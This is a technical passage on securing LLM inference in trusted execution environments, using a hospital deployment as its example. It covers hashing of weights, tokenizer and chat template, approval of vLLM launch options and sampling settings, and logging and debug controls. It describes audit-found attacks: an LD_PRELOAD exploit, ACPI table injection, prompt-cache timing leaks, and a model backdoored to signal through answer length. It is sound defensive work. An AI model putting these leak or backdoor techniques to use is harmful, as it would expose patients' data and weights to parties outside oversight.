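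Other changes produce a new hash without affecting the model's answers. For example, the lab could store the same numbers in 14 files instead of 28, or correct a spelling mistake in the model's description. Tinfoil numbers the layouts that its tool, Modelwrap, can produce, and the same revision of a model may get a different root hash under another layout. The July version of Modelwrap also mixes a value derived from the model's name and revision into the hashes, so identical files under a new name would get a new root hash. A mismatch is therefore not proof of tampering, though the machine must still not load the package.

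It is more dangerous when the answers change and the hash does not. This can happen if the lab hashes only the 28 weight files, because a language model also depends on several small files:

- The tokenizer gives each fragment of text a number. With the wrong vocabulary, the model receives the wrong numbers.
- The chat template arranges the instructions and the user's text in the form that the model saw in training. Someone could edit it to add a sentence to every request, for example telling the model to leave allergies out of discharge letters.
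- The configuration file describes the model's structure and contains constants for its calculations. Some wrong values stop the model from loading, but others may just make it worse at long documents.

All of these belong in the hashed package. OMS manifests can include them, and Modelwrap puts the model's whole directory into the image. The table compares the two approaches:

| Change | Hashes of the weight files | Root hash of the whole package | Answers |
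|---|---|---|---|
| Store the weights in fewer, larger files | Change | Changes | Same |
| Quantise from two bytes to one | Change | Changes | May change |
| Correct the model's description | Same | Changes | Same |
| Rebuild the image with another layout | Same | Changes | Same |
| Edit the chat template | Same | Changes | May change |
| Replace the tokenizer's vocabulary | Same | Changes | Change |
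| Load an adapter stored elsewhere | Same | Same | May change |
| Change a launch option or sampling setting | Same | Same | May change |

The last two rows are beyond the reach of any hash of the package, so the lab has to approve adapters and settings separately.

Hashing the individual tensors, the tables of numbers that make up a model, would remove some of the harmless mismatches, because the hashes could stay the same when the lab divides the weights among files differently. Sigstore says its tool may do this in future to improve speed. The hashes would have to include each tensor's name, shape and number format, because the same bytes represent different values in different formats.

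The same weights can carry different risks depending on their file format. A lab can save them in the pickle format, which may run code when a program opens the file, or in a format that contains only data. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule an organisation might apply regardless of the signature.

The lab can list the root hash of each package separately and record why it regards two of them as equivalent. For the copy in 14 files, it can compare every number with the original and show that they are identical. For the quantised copy, it can only test how similar the answers are to the original's on a sample of questions. If the hospital approved the model after checking summaries from the two-byte version, it has good reason to repeat the check on the one-byte version.

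### Encrypted weights

The lab encrypts its weights before uploading them, so it could hash either the encrypted files or the original ones. The cloud company can check a hash of the encrypted files without the key, which lets it detect a damaged copy before it tries to start the service. However, the hash changes whenever the lab encrypts the model with a new key, so using different keys for five cloud companies would give one model five hashes. The encrypted files also don't determine the weights on their own. With many encryption methods, decrypting them with a different key just produces different output, so a rule based on this hash has to fix the key as well.

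A hash of the original files stays the same whatever key the lab encrypts them with, and it identifies the weights that the serving code receives. Only someone who can decrypt the files can check it, which in the example means the lab and the TEE. Publishing the hash reveals very little, since nobody can guess 140 GB of numbers, but anyone who already has a copy packaged in the same way can confirm that it matches. An outsider could therefore discover that the lab's secret model was really an unmodified public one.

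Modelwrap uses the original files. Tinfoil also describes an encrypted variant, in which the tool builds the image with its hash tree and then encrypts it. When the machine reads a block, the kernel decrypts it and checks it against the root hash. Both steps are necessary because the encryption method, AES-XTS, keeps the contents secret but doesn't detect changes. An altered block would decrypt to nonsense without causing an error, but it would then fail the hash check.

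Each encrypted package has its own key, calculated from a master key and the package's root hash and identifier. The packing tool and the receiving machine use the same code to calculate it, and a machine that received the master key could calculate the key for every package encrypted under it. A lab with several secret models would be safer with a separate master key for each.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes another form of packaging, which Red Hat has explored with Tinfoil. The lab puts the weights in a container image, the standard package companies already use to distribute cloud software, then encrypts, signs and publishes it. The TEE fetches the image and obtains the key through attestation. Companies could use their existing storage and distribution systems, which would handle only encrypted data. Red Hat presents this as exploratory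 work and does not promise a supported product.

Container images also let a user check that downloaded files match what the publisher signed. Red Hat's signing tool can sign an image where it is stored and later test whether a set of local files matches the signed image. The tool's examples refer to images by "latest", a tag that can later point to a different image, so the lab should use the image's fixed hash in its approved list. Phala agreed to require fixed hashes for programs in dstack for the same reason.

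The format of these packages may become more uniform. CNCF (2025), the foundation that looks after Kubernetes, publishes ModelPack, a vendor-neutral specification for packaging and distributing models. A shared format would make it easier for different clouds to handle the same package, but two independently built packages would still have different hashes unless their builders wrote every byte in the same order.

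## Approving the serving code, its launch options and its sampling settings

The root hash shows that the machine has loaded the lab's exact weights, but the serving code determines what happens to them next. The code holds the decrypted weights and the hospital's records in the same protected memory, so a bad version could send out either. The code also controls how the model picks each word, and it can make a good model perform badly without changing the weights.

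### What the code may do with weights and prompts

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this code, which has to decrypt weights and prompts, must do nothing with them beyond what inference absolutely requires. To check this, an approver can list every way out of the TEE and work out which data can reach each one. For the hospital's service, the list includes the encrypted answers, the connection to the lab's key service, the logs, error messages and any files the code writes. Limiting which network addresses the TEE can contact shortens the list.

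Even a model's answers can reveal information about its weights. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, can return the probabilities of likely next words along with the text, with a default limit of 20 words at each position. A competitor could train an imitation more easily with these probabilities than with text alone, so the lab may want to turn them off.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the check easier by keeping the program general. In their design, a loader in the TEE receives an encrypted model, decrypts it and runs it. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy of the image could reverse-engineer it. The same loader can serve many models, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed one might rarely need to change. The lab and the hospital could then examine it once and reuse that work for each new model.

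Serving code can change often. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service that runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. Meta releases the service's base virtual machine image weekly to pick up kernel updates, so reviewers have about 52 versions to check each year, though most changes should be small. Meta keeps the application in a separate container, which it can update without changing the base image.

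A general loader also causes difficulty if the lab's architecture is both secret and unusual, because any calculation the loader doesn't support needs new code. If the lab puts that code in the public image, it reveals part of the architecture. If the lab ships the code with the encrypted weights instead, the hospital can't inspect a program that will handle its records. The lab could avoid both problems by describing the model in a format that contains only data, as long as the loader supports every operation the model needs.

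According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND, requires the code in the TEE to be "prespecified, audited, and signed" for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. This applies at RAND's two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. Fixing the code in advance rules out programs that the machine fetches later. The audit has to establish that the code doesn't leak the weights and uses them only as the AI workload requires. The signature ties the approval to one exact version and to whoever signed it.

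RAND wrote this condition to protect weights, so the hospital needs an audit that follows its own data too.

### From source code to the running program

An auditor has to be able to read the code, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements that allow this. With shared source, the lab and the cloud company own the code together, and both check that it protects their own interests. The hospital depends on the cloud company to protect patient data. With open source, the hospital can read the code or pay someone else to read it.

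But the machine runs a compiled binary, and whoever builds it could add something that isn't in the source. If the lab does the building, the cloud company and the hospital can't rule out that it added a way to copy prompts. If the cloud company does, the lab has the same worry about its weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give three ways to deal with this:

- The parties use a reproducible build, which always produces the same bytes from the same source. One party publishes the binary, and the others build their own copies and compare them. Compiling the program, making the container image and packaging that image for the TEE all have to be reproducible.
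- An analyst compares the binary with the source, using tools such as BinDiff. This works without a reproducible build but takes more judgement.
- The parties use a binary from a third party or an open-source project, which publishes evidence from one of the first two methods. They have to check that the evidence is genuine.

The first method is the strongest because comparing bytes detects even a small hidden change. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an audit of Meta's service by the security company Trail of Bits before its launch, shows how small such a change could be. The auditors found that someone at Meta compiled the bootloader by hand and that the machines fetched it from internal storage. They described how an engineer could replace the bootloader with a version that checks only the first 4 bytes of the kernel's 32-byte hash. The service would still behave normally in tests.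 The engineer could then try altered startup files until one matched those 4 bytes, which would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average, few enough for a computer to manage.

Meta responded with automatic builds that record where each binary came from. Trail of Bits considered the problem only partly resolved, because the images were still not fully reproducible and outsiders could not gain full assurance from the source code alone.

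A reproducible build doesn't reveal a fault in the source, or in a compiler that all the parties use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point to a 2016 conference talk that showed developers had used an unencrypted connection to download tools for building secure enclaves, so an attacker on the network could have replaced the tools. To limit the risk from libraries, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty container image and adding only what the program needs, but a serving program like vLLM still needs a lot of third-party code.

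### How launch options change what approved code does

Suppose all this has gone well, and the lab has approved the hash of an image containing vLLM. Whoever starts the program still chooses its launch options. The ones below all come from vLLM's documentation:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--trust-remote-code` | Trusts and runs code that comes with the model or tokenizer |
| `--middleware` | Adds a component that can handle requests before the rest of the server does |
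| `--tool-parser-plugin`, `--reasoning-parser-plugin`, `--io-processor-plugin` | Load additional code for processing inputs or outputs |
| `--logits-processors` | Loads code that can change the model's scores for possible next words |
| `--tokenizer`, `--chat-template` | Can replace the files in the model's package |
| `--hf-overrides` | Changes values from the model's configuration file |
| `--quantization` | Selects a method for storing the weights less precisely |
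| `--config` | Reads more options from a file |

The entries in the first four rows can bring in code that nobody examined when approving the image. If a model's code comes from Hugging Face and the operator doesn't specify a revision, vLLM uses the default version, which the publisher can change later.

The options in the next three rows weaken the guarantee from the root hash. The lab's package can match its approved hash while vLLM loads the tokenizer from another folder. Some quantisation methods can also round the weights as they load, which leaves the files on disk and their root hash unchanged.

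When an option is left out, vLLM uses a default. If nobody specifies a model, the default is Qwen3-0.6B, a public model with less than a hundredth as many weights as the lab's. Other defaults depend on the model's files or the machine's memory, and a new version of vLLM may change them. The lab therefore has to approve the settings together with a particular version of the code.

Environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits when it starts, can change its behavior as much as launch options can. On Linux, `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load a chosen library before its others, and `PYTHONPATH` adds directories where Python looks for code. vLLM can check its environment at startup, but by default a failed check doesn't raise an error.

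Some code doesn't exist until the service is running. Serving programs often compile GPU kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic, to suit a particular model and chip. They may save the compiled kernels so the next start is faster. If the kernels are saved on the cloud company's disk, the company could replace them with code that copies prompts.

Meta treats its cache of compiled kernels as a separate artifact and checks it before loading. Apple goes further and prevents its machines from compiling or adding code while they run. The hospital's service could also let measured code compile the kernels inside the TEE at each start, which would take longer but leave no cache on the disk.

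The surrounding platform's settings also matter. In a Kubernetes version of NVIDIA's architecture, described in its *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential computing software control the runtime policy and the key broker's configuration. NVIDIA counts both as part of what the parties must trust.

### What auditors found at WhatsApp

Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's service and rated eight of them high severity. One of the eight involved environment variables that the virtual machine read after its measurement.

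When the machine started, its host supplied a disk with certificates, configuration files and proofs from a transparency log. Startup code copied certain files from this disk into the machine. One of them set environment variables for a service that ran with full privileges, and nothing measured or validated the disk. The auditors described how an engineer at Meta could exploit this:

1. The engineer writes a malicious library and names it `evil.json`. The startup code copies any file ending in `.json` from the folder for transparency proofs, so it copies this one too.
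2. In the environment file, the engineer sets `LD_PRELOAD` to the path of `evil.json`.
3. The service starts and loads the library, which replaces the main program with one that sends user data to the engineer through the logs.

The attestation would still pass, because none of this changes the measured image. Meta's fix allows only the environment variables on a predefined list. Their values can have at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. `LD_PRELOAD` is not on the list, and the path would fail anyway because it contains slashes. Trail of Bits also recommended that Meta pass outside data through configuration files instead of environment variables.

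The auditors also found that the measurement didn't cover the ACPI tables, which the host supplied. These tables describe a machine's hardware to its operating system and can contain small programs that the operating system runs while it starts. The auditors built a table describing a fake device and used it to write to a memory address of their choice inside the virtual machine. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that compares the tables with an expected hash, which is now part of the measurement.

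A third, less serious problem was that the main service started even if a required check failed. The machine checked that the model and its prompts had valid proofs from the transparency log. The developers had declared that the service required this check, but the tool that built the image ignored the declaration. Meta corrected this, and testing showed that the service now refuses to start if the check fails. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) argues that deliberately giving a system bad inputs could have caught many of the problems the audit found.

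Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly resolved four. It left eight unresolved, all of low or informational severity. The audit covers one service at one time, so it can't show how common such problems are. But these came from ordinary startup scripts and configuration files, which other services also have.

The auditors also found that Meta loaded its weights from pickle files, which can run hidden code when opened. Meta fixed this by moving to vLLM, which, according to Trail of Bits, doesn't load such files. But vLLM's documentation still lists PyTorch's older format, traditionally based on pickle, as a fallback when the weights aren't in the data-only safetensors format. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict by default what these files can do. An approver can avoid pickle files altogether by allowing only safetensors.

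### Settings that change the answers

Code that leaks no confidential data can still give the hospital worse answers than the hospital got in testing. The cloud company may have a reason to allow this, since shorter answers and less precise arithmetic cost less to produce.

The approved list doesn't have to set every value in advance. A customer can choose a setting freely if it affects only that customer's answers and reveals nothing about the weights or other people's data. Limits are useful where some values would be harmful or use too much of a shared machine's capacity. The remaining settings need one fixed value, usually because they apply to the whole server.

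#### Fixed settings

The settings should fix the numerical precision, because vLLM's automatic setting chooses a number format based on the model's files, and quantisation at loading can reduce the precision further. The hospital tested the two-byte version, so the settings should require two-byte numbers and no additional quantisation.

Context length, the amount of text that the model can take into account at once, is limited by memory. The lab's weights leave about 43 GB free on the GPU. Suppose the model has 80 layers, and for each token each layer stores 8 pairs of lists with 128 two-byte numbers in each list, as in some open models of this size. Each token then takes up:

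2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes × 80 layers = 327,680 bytes

A request with 32,768 tokens therefore needs 10.7 GB, and the GPU can handle three at once with some memory left for other work. vLLM can also choose the longest context that fits, but then the same approved setting would produce different limits on different machines, and one machine might accept a patient history that is too long for another.

Fallback to another model is a bigger change. When the 70-billion-parameter model is busy, a service could send some requests to a smaller one, and the hospital would get fluent summaries that might miss a drug interaction. The model name in the response might not reveal the switch, because vLLM returns whatever name the operator has configured. The lab can forbid fallback. If it doesn't, it should list the smaller model's root hash and have measured code report which model answered.

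Red Hat's *vLLM arguments reference* describes a technique in which a small draft model proposes words and the main model verifies them. If the verification works properly, the main model still determines the answer, but the draft model also processes the hospital's records, so its weights need approval too.

Prompt caches can expose one customer's text to another. The service can store its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, which saves time if all the hospital's requests begin with the same two pages of instructions. But if customers share the cache, someone at another company could guess how a patient's record begins and send that text in a prompt. If the answer starts unusually quickly, the guess was probably right. Meta avoids this by keeping cached results only for the duration of a request. A service could also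 give each customer a separate cache, which would preserve most of the time savings for the hospital.

#### Bounded settings

Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. The model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the serving code turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. Suppose the model is writing a dosage and has only two candidate words, "daily" with a score of 3 and "weekly" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it writes "weekly" 1.8 per cent of the time. This rises to 12 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 27 per cent at 2. The hospital may want some variety in the wording of its letters, but it does not need a temperature of 2.

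A request can override the default temperature in the settings. To enforce a range, the lab needs measured code that checks each request before passing it to vLLM.

An answer needs a token limit so that one customer can't occupy the machine for an hour. But if the limit is too low, a hospital's discharge letter might end before the list of medicines. vLLM applies a token maximum in its generation settings to the whole server, and by default it reads those settings from the model's files. So a low limit could come from a file that nobody at the hospital has looked at.

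The length of an answer can also reveal information, because encryption doesn't hide it. Trail of Bits described a model trained to give very long answers whenever certain words appeared in a prompt, so that a person watching the network could pick out those requests. The auditors recommended padding the answers and considering a strict maximum length. Meta left the issue unresolved, arguing that the attack was difficult and would reveal little.

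#### Settings the customer chooses

Apple's client sends the prompt, the requested model and the inference parameters together, encrypted so that only machines it has checked can read them. In the same way, the hospital could set the temperature to 0.2 for a summary and 0.7 for a friendly letter, and the cloud company could not change either value in transit. The approver would still have to check that the serving code follows the request, because the code could ignore it.

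Either the hospital or the lab can write the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text. If the hospital writes it, the client can send it in the encrypted request, but if the lab does, its exact text belongs in the approved settings or in a file with an approved hash. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a second WhatsApp audit, describes a log at Cloudflare that contains hashes of the system's prompts.

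Such a hash has to cover file names as well as contents. Trail of Bits found that Meta hashed each file in a folder, put the hashes in alphabetical order of file name and hashed the result, leaving out the names. Suppose a folder contains these two files:

- `summarize_long_conversations.json`, with instructions for long conversations
- `summarize_short_conversations.json`, with instructions for short ones

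Someone could rename the first file `ignored.json` and give its old name to the second. The contents would stay in the same order, so the hash wouldn't change, but the service would now use the short instructions for long conversations. Meta left this unresolved too, replying that these folders can't contain code that the machine would run and that its internal reviews make the attack harder. This makes it less likely that someone could use the flaw to steal data, but the wrong instructions could still spoil the summaries. The manifests in the previous section avoid the problem because they pair each hash with a file's path.

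### An approved settings file for the hospital's service

The lab can put these decisions in the settings file whose hash is in the boot command line. Measured startup code can then read the file, translate the relevant lines into vLLM options, and reject the file if any line is unknown, missing or repeated. A separate measured program, the request checker, can enforce the limits on individual requests.

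| Line | What it settles |
|---|---|
| `weights_root=9f3c…` | The machine accepts only the package with this root hash, including its tokenizer and chat template. |
| `model=/models/lab-70b` | vLLM loads that package and not its default model. |
| `load-format=safetensors` | The weights have to be in a format that contains only data. |
| `trust-remote-code=false` | vLLM doesn't run code that comes with the model. |
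| `plugins=none` | The startup code passes no middleware, plugins or logits processors to vLLM. |
| `environment=clean` | The startup code discards inherited variables and sets only those listed in the measured image. |
| `kernel_cache=memory` | The TEE compiles its GPU kernels at each start and saves none to the cloud company's disk. |
| `dtype=bfloat16` | The model calculates with a particular two-byte number format. |
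| `quantization=none` | vLLM doesn't round the weights further as it loads them. |
| `max-model-len=32768` | Prompt and answer together can have up to 32,768 tokens on every machine. |
| `generation-config=vllm` | vLLM ignores the sampling defaults in the model's files. |
| `temperature=0.2` | A request that doesn't specify a temperature gets this one. |
| `temperature_range=0-1` | The request checker rejects values outside this range. |
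| `max_new_tokens=4096` | No answer can be longer, but a request can ask for a shorter one. |
| `max-logprobs=0` | The service doesn't return the model's probabilities. |
| `system_prompt=request` | The hospital sends its own standing instructions, and the service adds none. |
| `fallback_model=none` | A busy service returns an error and doesn't use another model. |
| `prefix_cache=off` | No request reuses the stored results of an earlier one. |
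| `log_prompts=0` | The service keeps patient records out of its logs, which need further rules of their own. |
| `adapters=none` | The service loads no extra weights until the parties have approved them. |

Some of these choices slow the service. It has to compile kernels at each start, and with the prompt cache off, it processes the hospital's standing instructions again for every letter. If that proves too slow, the lab can approve a separate cache for each customer, which requires changing one line of the file and the code that enforces that line.

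The hospital can change the temperature for each letter without new approval. To change the default temperature, even from 0.2 to 0.3, the lab has to approve a new file.

The lab should also test whether the code enforces each line. A test machine should not start with an altered file, should discard a forbidden environment variable, and should reject a request with a temperature of 5. Tests that involve new settings need their own approved hashes. Otherwise the hash check would stop the machine before a mistake in a file reached the code that is supposed to reject it.

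Even with identical settings, two runs can produce slightly different text. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it handles other requests at the same time, and the resulting small rounding differences can occasionally change which word comes next. So if the hospital repeats its acceptance test after an update, it should compare the medical content of the summaries, not their exact wording.

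## Logging, telemetry and debug settings as part of what is approved

The approved settings file contains the line `log_prompts=0`. Suppose some of the hospital's discharge letters start arriving without their last paragraph, and an engineer at the lab wants to see the requests behind the incomplete letters. She changes the line to `log_prompts=1` and the lab approves the new file, so the key broker still releases the weights key. The service now writes every prompt to a log outside the TEE. If the hospital sends 2,000 records a day and the engineer forgets to change the line back for two weeks, the log will hold 28,000 records.

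The hospital's client detects this only if the hospital keeps its own reference values. If the client accepts any file the lab has approved, it keeps sending records.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference architecture for running private models on customers' machines, states this limit. The architecture protects against administrators who read memory from outside and against debugging tools attached to the workload, but not against "payload logging by the application itself". A TEE stops others from reading the memory of the program inside it, but it can't distinguish an answer from a copy of a patient record in the text the program sends out.

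NVIDIA has the data owner decide what the service may log and how long to keep the logs, and the application's developer has to implement that decision. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the model provider controls which events the software emits, and the operator controls whether to collect them. The data owner therefore relies on other parties' code and machines to enforce its decision, and it needs the logging settings on the approved list to check that they do.

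### Ways out of the TEE

The request log is only the most obvious way for a prompt to leave. The table lists the others, with the setting that controls each one:

| Way out | What could leave | What controls it | Does the attestation usually cover the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request log | Prompts and answers | Launch options and log level | Only if the designers measure the settings file and environment |
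| Standard output and error messages | Anything the program prints | The program's code, and a platform setting that forwards the text | The code, yes; the forwarding setting, often only through a policy that limits it |
| Traces | Details attached to each step of a request | The collector's address and the list of permitted details | Only if the designers measure the settings file |
| Metrics labels | Text attached to a count | The code that defines the metrics, or a list of permitted labels | Yes, if both are in the image |
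| Crash dumps | A copy of memory, with prompts, keys or weights | Kernel and container settings | Usually, because they are in the image or boot command line |
| GPU profiling | Detailed activity of the chip | The GPU's operating mode | In the GPU's own attestation |
| Remote shell | Anything the logged-in person can read | The software in the image, and the platform's right to start commands | The software, yes; the right, only if a measured policy sets it |
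| Emergency access | The same as a remote shell | Staff procedures and passwords | No, though it covers any shell or debug image they rely on |

vLLM shows how easy it is to get the first row wrong. One option turns on request logging. At the ordinary log level the program then records each request's identifier and parameters, but at the debug level it also records the prompt. An environment variable sets the level. The line `log_prompts=0` therefore protects the records only if measured startup code turns it into the right values for both.

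Programs can also print prompts by accident. If the serving code can't read a date in a record, its error message may quote the whole sentence around the date. A trace, which records the steps a request goes through and how long each takes, may also contain the prompt if a developer attached it while looking for a fault. NVIDIA recommends keeping logging and tracing of such content off by default.

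A metric is usually a number, such as a count of failed requests, but developers add labels to break it down. Labelling by hospital department is fairly harmless, but labelling by patient name puts the names in the monitoring system. Google deals with this in Encrypted Zone, a system for running code that outsiders haven't inspected. A separate program, the enforcer, intercepts the metrics before they leave the TEE and removes every metric whose name is not on an approved list. It also removes every label that could take an unlimited range of values, since a free-text label could carry an entire prompt. Malicious code could still send a message through the permitted values, but slowly, because a label with eight possible values carries at most three bits each time.

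In the same system's current Developer Preview, standard output and error messages bypass the enforcer. Google plans to either turn these streams off in the production release or require a visible emergency event before anyone can read them.

Crash reports need more care than ordinary logs because they can copy whatever was in memory. Meta leaves out any part of a crash report that it can't match to known code, because that part may contain user data after a memory error. Meta also relies on the GPU's confidential mode to lock the chip's performance counters.

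The attestation can't cover logs on the hospital's own computers. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp could log sensitive data about AI requests on the user's device, and rated the problem low severity. But if a hospital's client software wrote every prompt to a shared drive, no TEE could prevent that leak.

### Hardware debug modes

Processors that run confidential VMs have a debug mode, which developers use to look inside a VM during testing. On AMD's SEV-SNP, each VM starts with a guest policy that includes a bit permitting debugging. If that bit is set, the host can have the chip's security processor decrypt the VM's memory. Intel's TDX has a debug attribute that similarly gives the host access to the VM.

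The signed attestation lists both settings in their own fields, separate from the software measurement. The cloud company could therefore launch the lab's exact image with debugging on, and the measurement would still match the reference value. To prevent this, the key broker and the hospital's client must both check the debug field and refuse any machine that permits debugging.

Such fields are easy to overlook. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's client didn't enforce all the protections available in AMD's guest policy. In the October 2026 version of its security guide, Meta says that clients now have the accepted guest and platform policies built in.

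GPUs need the same check. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that starts up much like the confidential mode but leaves out protections and keeps the performance counters available. The checker must use the GPU's attestation to confirm that the chip is not in this mode.

### What the platforms let an approver control

#### Google Confidential Space

Google Cloud's Confidential Space runs a packaged program in a confidential VM, using either a debug image or a production image. The debug image includes an SSH server, so an engineer can log in remotely and open a shell inside the program's container. It also keeps the VM running after the program finishes. Google tells users to switch to the production image before they work with sensitive data.

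A data owner can tell production images from debug images in the attestation. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* explains that production images have support attributes, such as STABLE, and debug images have none. The data owner has to remember to require one. NCC Group (2025), reviewing the system for Google, warned that leaving out this check could let a program on a debug image access a customer's resources on Amazon's cloud.

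Log forwarding has a separate control. Google Cloud's *Workload metadata variables* lists a setting, `tee-container-log-redirect`, with which the operator can send the program's output to Google's logging service, to the machine's serial console or to both. It is off by default. The program's author can restrict the operator's choice with a label in the container image, and Google Cloud's *Launch policies* confirms that the label overrides the operator's setting. The label has three possible values:

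- `debugonly`, the default, permits forwarding only on the debug image.
- `always` permits it on the production image too.
- `never` forbids it.

In the example, the lab writes the label and the cloud company is the operator. The hospital wants to know that the label isn't set to `always`. Google Cloud lists an attestation value that a data owner can use to test for a changed start command, but for log forwarding it lists only the author's label. Without a listed value to test, the hospital can read the label once and then approve the exact hash of the container image, which covers the label.

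#### Azure and Confidential Containers

On Azure, Microsoft's confidential containers run under a policy that specifies what each container may do. The setting `allow_stdio_access` determines whether the host can read a container's output. Other settings permit runtime logs and stack dumps, and the policy lists any commands that may be run inside the container. Microsoft's policy-writing tool permits access to output unless the author turns it off, so an author who relies on the defaults may leave output readable by the host. The tool's debug option permits a shell, runtime logs and stack dumps. The AMD attestation includes a hash of the policy in a field that stays fixed after launch, so a checker can require one exact policy.

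Confidential Containers, an open-source project, brings similar controls to Kubernetes. NVIDIA's *Introduction* describes how Kubernetes schedules the work while each group of containers runs in its own small confidential VM. A program inside the VM, the agent, checks each request from Kubernetes against a policy. Denying `ReadStreamRequest` stops the operator from fetching a container's output with the usual log command, and denying `ExecProcessRequest` stops the operator from opening a shell in the container. Some default policies permit everything, so the hospital should check the policy hash in the attestation and read the policy it corresponds to.

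These controls restrict what the host can collect, but they don't stop the serving code from sending its own logs to the lab over the network. The approver still has to read the code and limit the addresses it can contact.

### Apple's design

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to guard against accidents as well as attacks. Its 2024 description of the service gives examples from ordinary cloud services. A new software version might add routine logging that happens to include user data. A load balancer that decrypts traffic might log thousands of requests while someone is troubleshooting. An administrator who rescues files from a failing server might copy user data along with them. Any of these could happen at a company that sincerely promised not to log prompts.

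Apple's solution was to leave debugging tools out of the software. Its machines have no remote shell or interactive debugger, and staff can't switch on Developer Mode. Since the machines can't load new code while they run, an engineer can't add a debugging tool during an outage.

Apple also left out general-purpose logging, which lets developers write any text to a log. Log records can leave Apple's machines only if Apple has specified and audited their structure in advance. Several independent layers of review check that these records don't accidentally expose user data. Apple replaced the usual monitoring software with purpose-built components that give operations staff a small, fixed set of metrics.

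A program called `splunkloggingd` filters the logs before they leave the machine. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced the publication of the program's source code, under a licence that limits its use. Researchers can also run, change and debug the service's software in a virtual machine on a Mac, so they can try to get a prompt past the filter. Apple offers up to $50,000 for a report of accidental disclosure caused by a deployment or configuration fault, and up to $250,000 for a remote attack that gives access to a user's request data outside the protected machines.

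User data written to disk by mistake doesn't stay readable for long, because the machine generates new random keys for its data volume at every restart and doesn't save the old ones. The program that runs the model also deletes a request's data after answering it.

Most of this account comes from Apple. Outsiders can check some of it against the published filter, but a filter that permits a field called "error detail" can't stop developers from putting a prompt in it. Apple relies on its own reviewers to prevent that. Some settings can also change after startup. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a 2026 contents list for Apple's security guide that includes a section on properties Apple can update while a machine runs. A reviewer would want to check that none of these properties can loosen the log filter.

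Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the service beyond Apple's own chips to Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. In those data centres, the ban on privileged access covers the host's firmware and operating system as well as the confidential VM. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview in 2026, so requests made during the preview may have had fewer protections.

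### What the operator needs to know

The cloud company wants logs so it can find out why a machine stopped answering, charge the hospital for what it used, and notice if a thief uses a stolen hospital password to write fraudulent emails with the model. A service can be hard to run with too little information. In Confidential Space, for example, when a program fails, Google Cloud tells the operator only that the program finished with a non-zero return code.

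For the hospital, a log of prompts is a second copy of its patient records, on machines it doesn't control. A thief could steal the copy, a court could order the company to hand it over, and the company might keep it for years. The hospital would also have trouble finding out who had read it.

These interests conflict less than they seem to. NVIDIA argues that operators need signals about health, capacity, failures and attestation, but don't need prompts, answers, weights or keys. This is convincing for billing and most faults, but less so for faults that occur only with certain text and for abuse, which is often visible only in the content.

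Meta's system for WhatsApp keeps complete log files inside the TEE, where staff can't reach them, and exports only log messages that match an approved pattern. The patterns are in the measured image, so changing one changes the attestation. Listing approved patterns is safer than listing forbidden messages, because a new kind of message stays inside the TEE until someone has reviewed it. Meta exports no operating system logs and has disabled SSH and console access in production.

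There are two exceptions. The machine can export logs unfiltered until it has generated its encryption keys and linked them to the attestation. No user can have sent it a message before then, and it can't return to this phase later. Meta also exports the application's numeric counters without filtering them inside the TEE, on the grounds that they contain no user data. But code can store text in a counter as character codes, so this exception relies on the people who review the counters.

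#### A fixed record for each request

The lab could give the hospital's service one permitted log record, with these fields and no others:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 14:00 to 15:00 | Connecting faults with updates or busy periods |
| Software version | 41 | Finding the version that introduced a fault |
| Result, from a fixed list | `length_limit` | Diagnosing faults |
| Prompt length | 1,800 tokens | Billing |
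| Answer length | 4,096 tokens | Billing |
| Time taken, rounded | 60 seconds | Planning capacity |

This record would have solved the problem with the discharge letters. Without reading any of them, the engineer would have seen that the incomplete letters all ended at the limit of 4,096 tokens.

The results field must not accept free text, or an error message could put a patient's name there. Measured code should build the record from permitted values, so the serving code can't add its own fields.

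#### Counts and minimum group sizes

A log record can identify someone even if it contains no text. For example, a 30,000-token prompt logged at 3 a.m. may belong to the only patient admitted that night. The service can avoid this by adding up the records inside the TEE and exporting only totals, and one total a month is enough for billing.

For smaller groups, the lab can set a minimum size. Suppose the service reports a department's hourly request count only if it is at least 20. If cardiology sent 41 requests and oncology sent 3, the service reports only cardiology's count. But if it also reports the hospital's total of 44, anyone can subtract 41 and learn that oncology sent 3. The measured code therefore has to withhold the total too, or combine small departments into a larger group.

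Frequent readings can cause a similar leak, because a jump in memory use may coincide with one person's request. Meta limits how often its machines report processor and memory use, and reports these figures only for the whole system. Staff can request more detailed diagnostics, but the machine limits how often.

#### Logs that only the hospital can open

Some faults are hard to find without the text. To help find them, the TEE could encrypt a full record of each request with the hospital's public key and give the encrypted record to the cloud company to store. When a letter goes wrong, the hospital would decrypt its record, remove the patient's details and send the rest to the lab.

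The hospital's public key has to be in the measured settings. Otherwise the cloud company could substitute its own key and read the logs. The hospital also has to protect the private key and decide when to delete old records, because anyone who steals that key and the stored logs can read every prompt in them.

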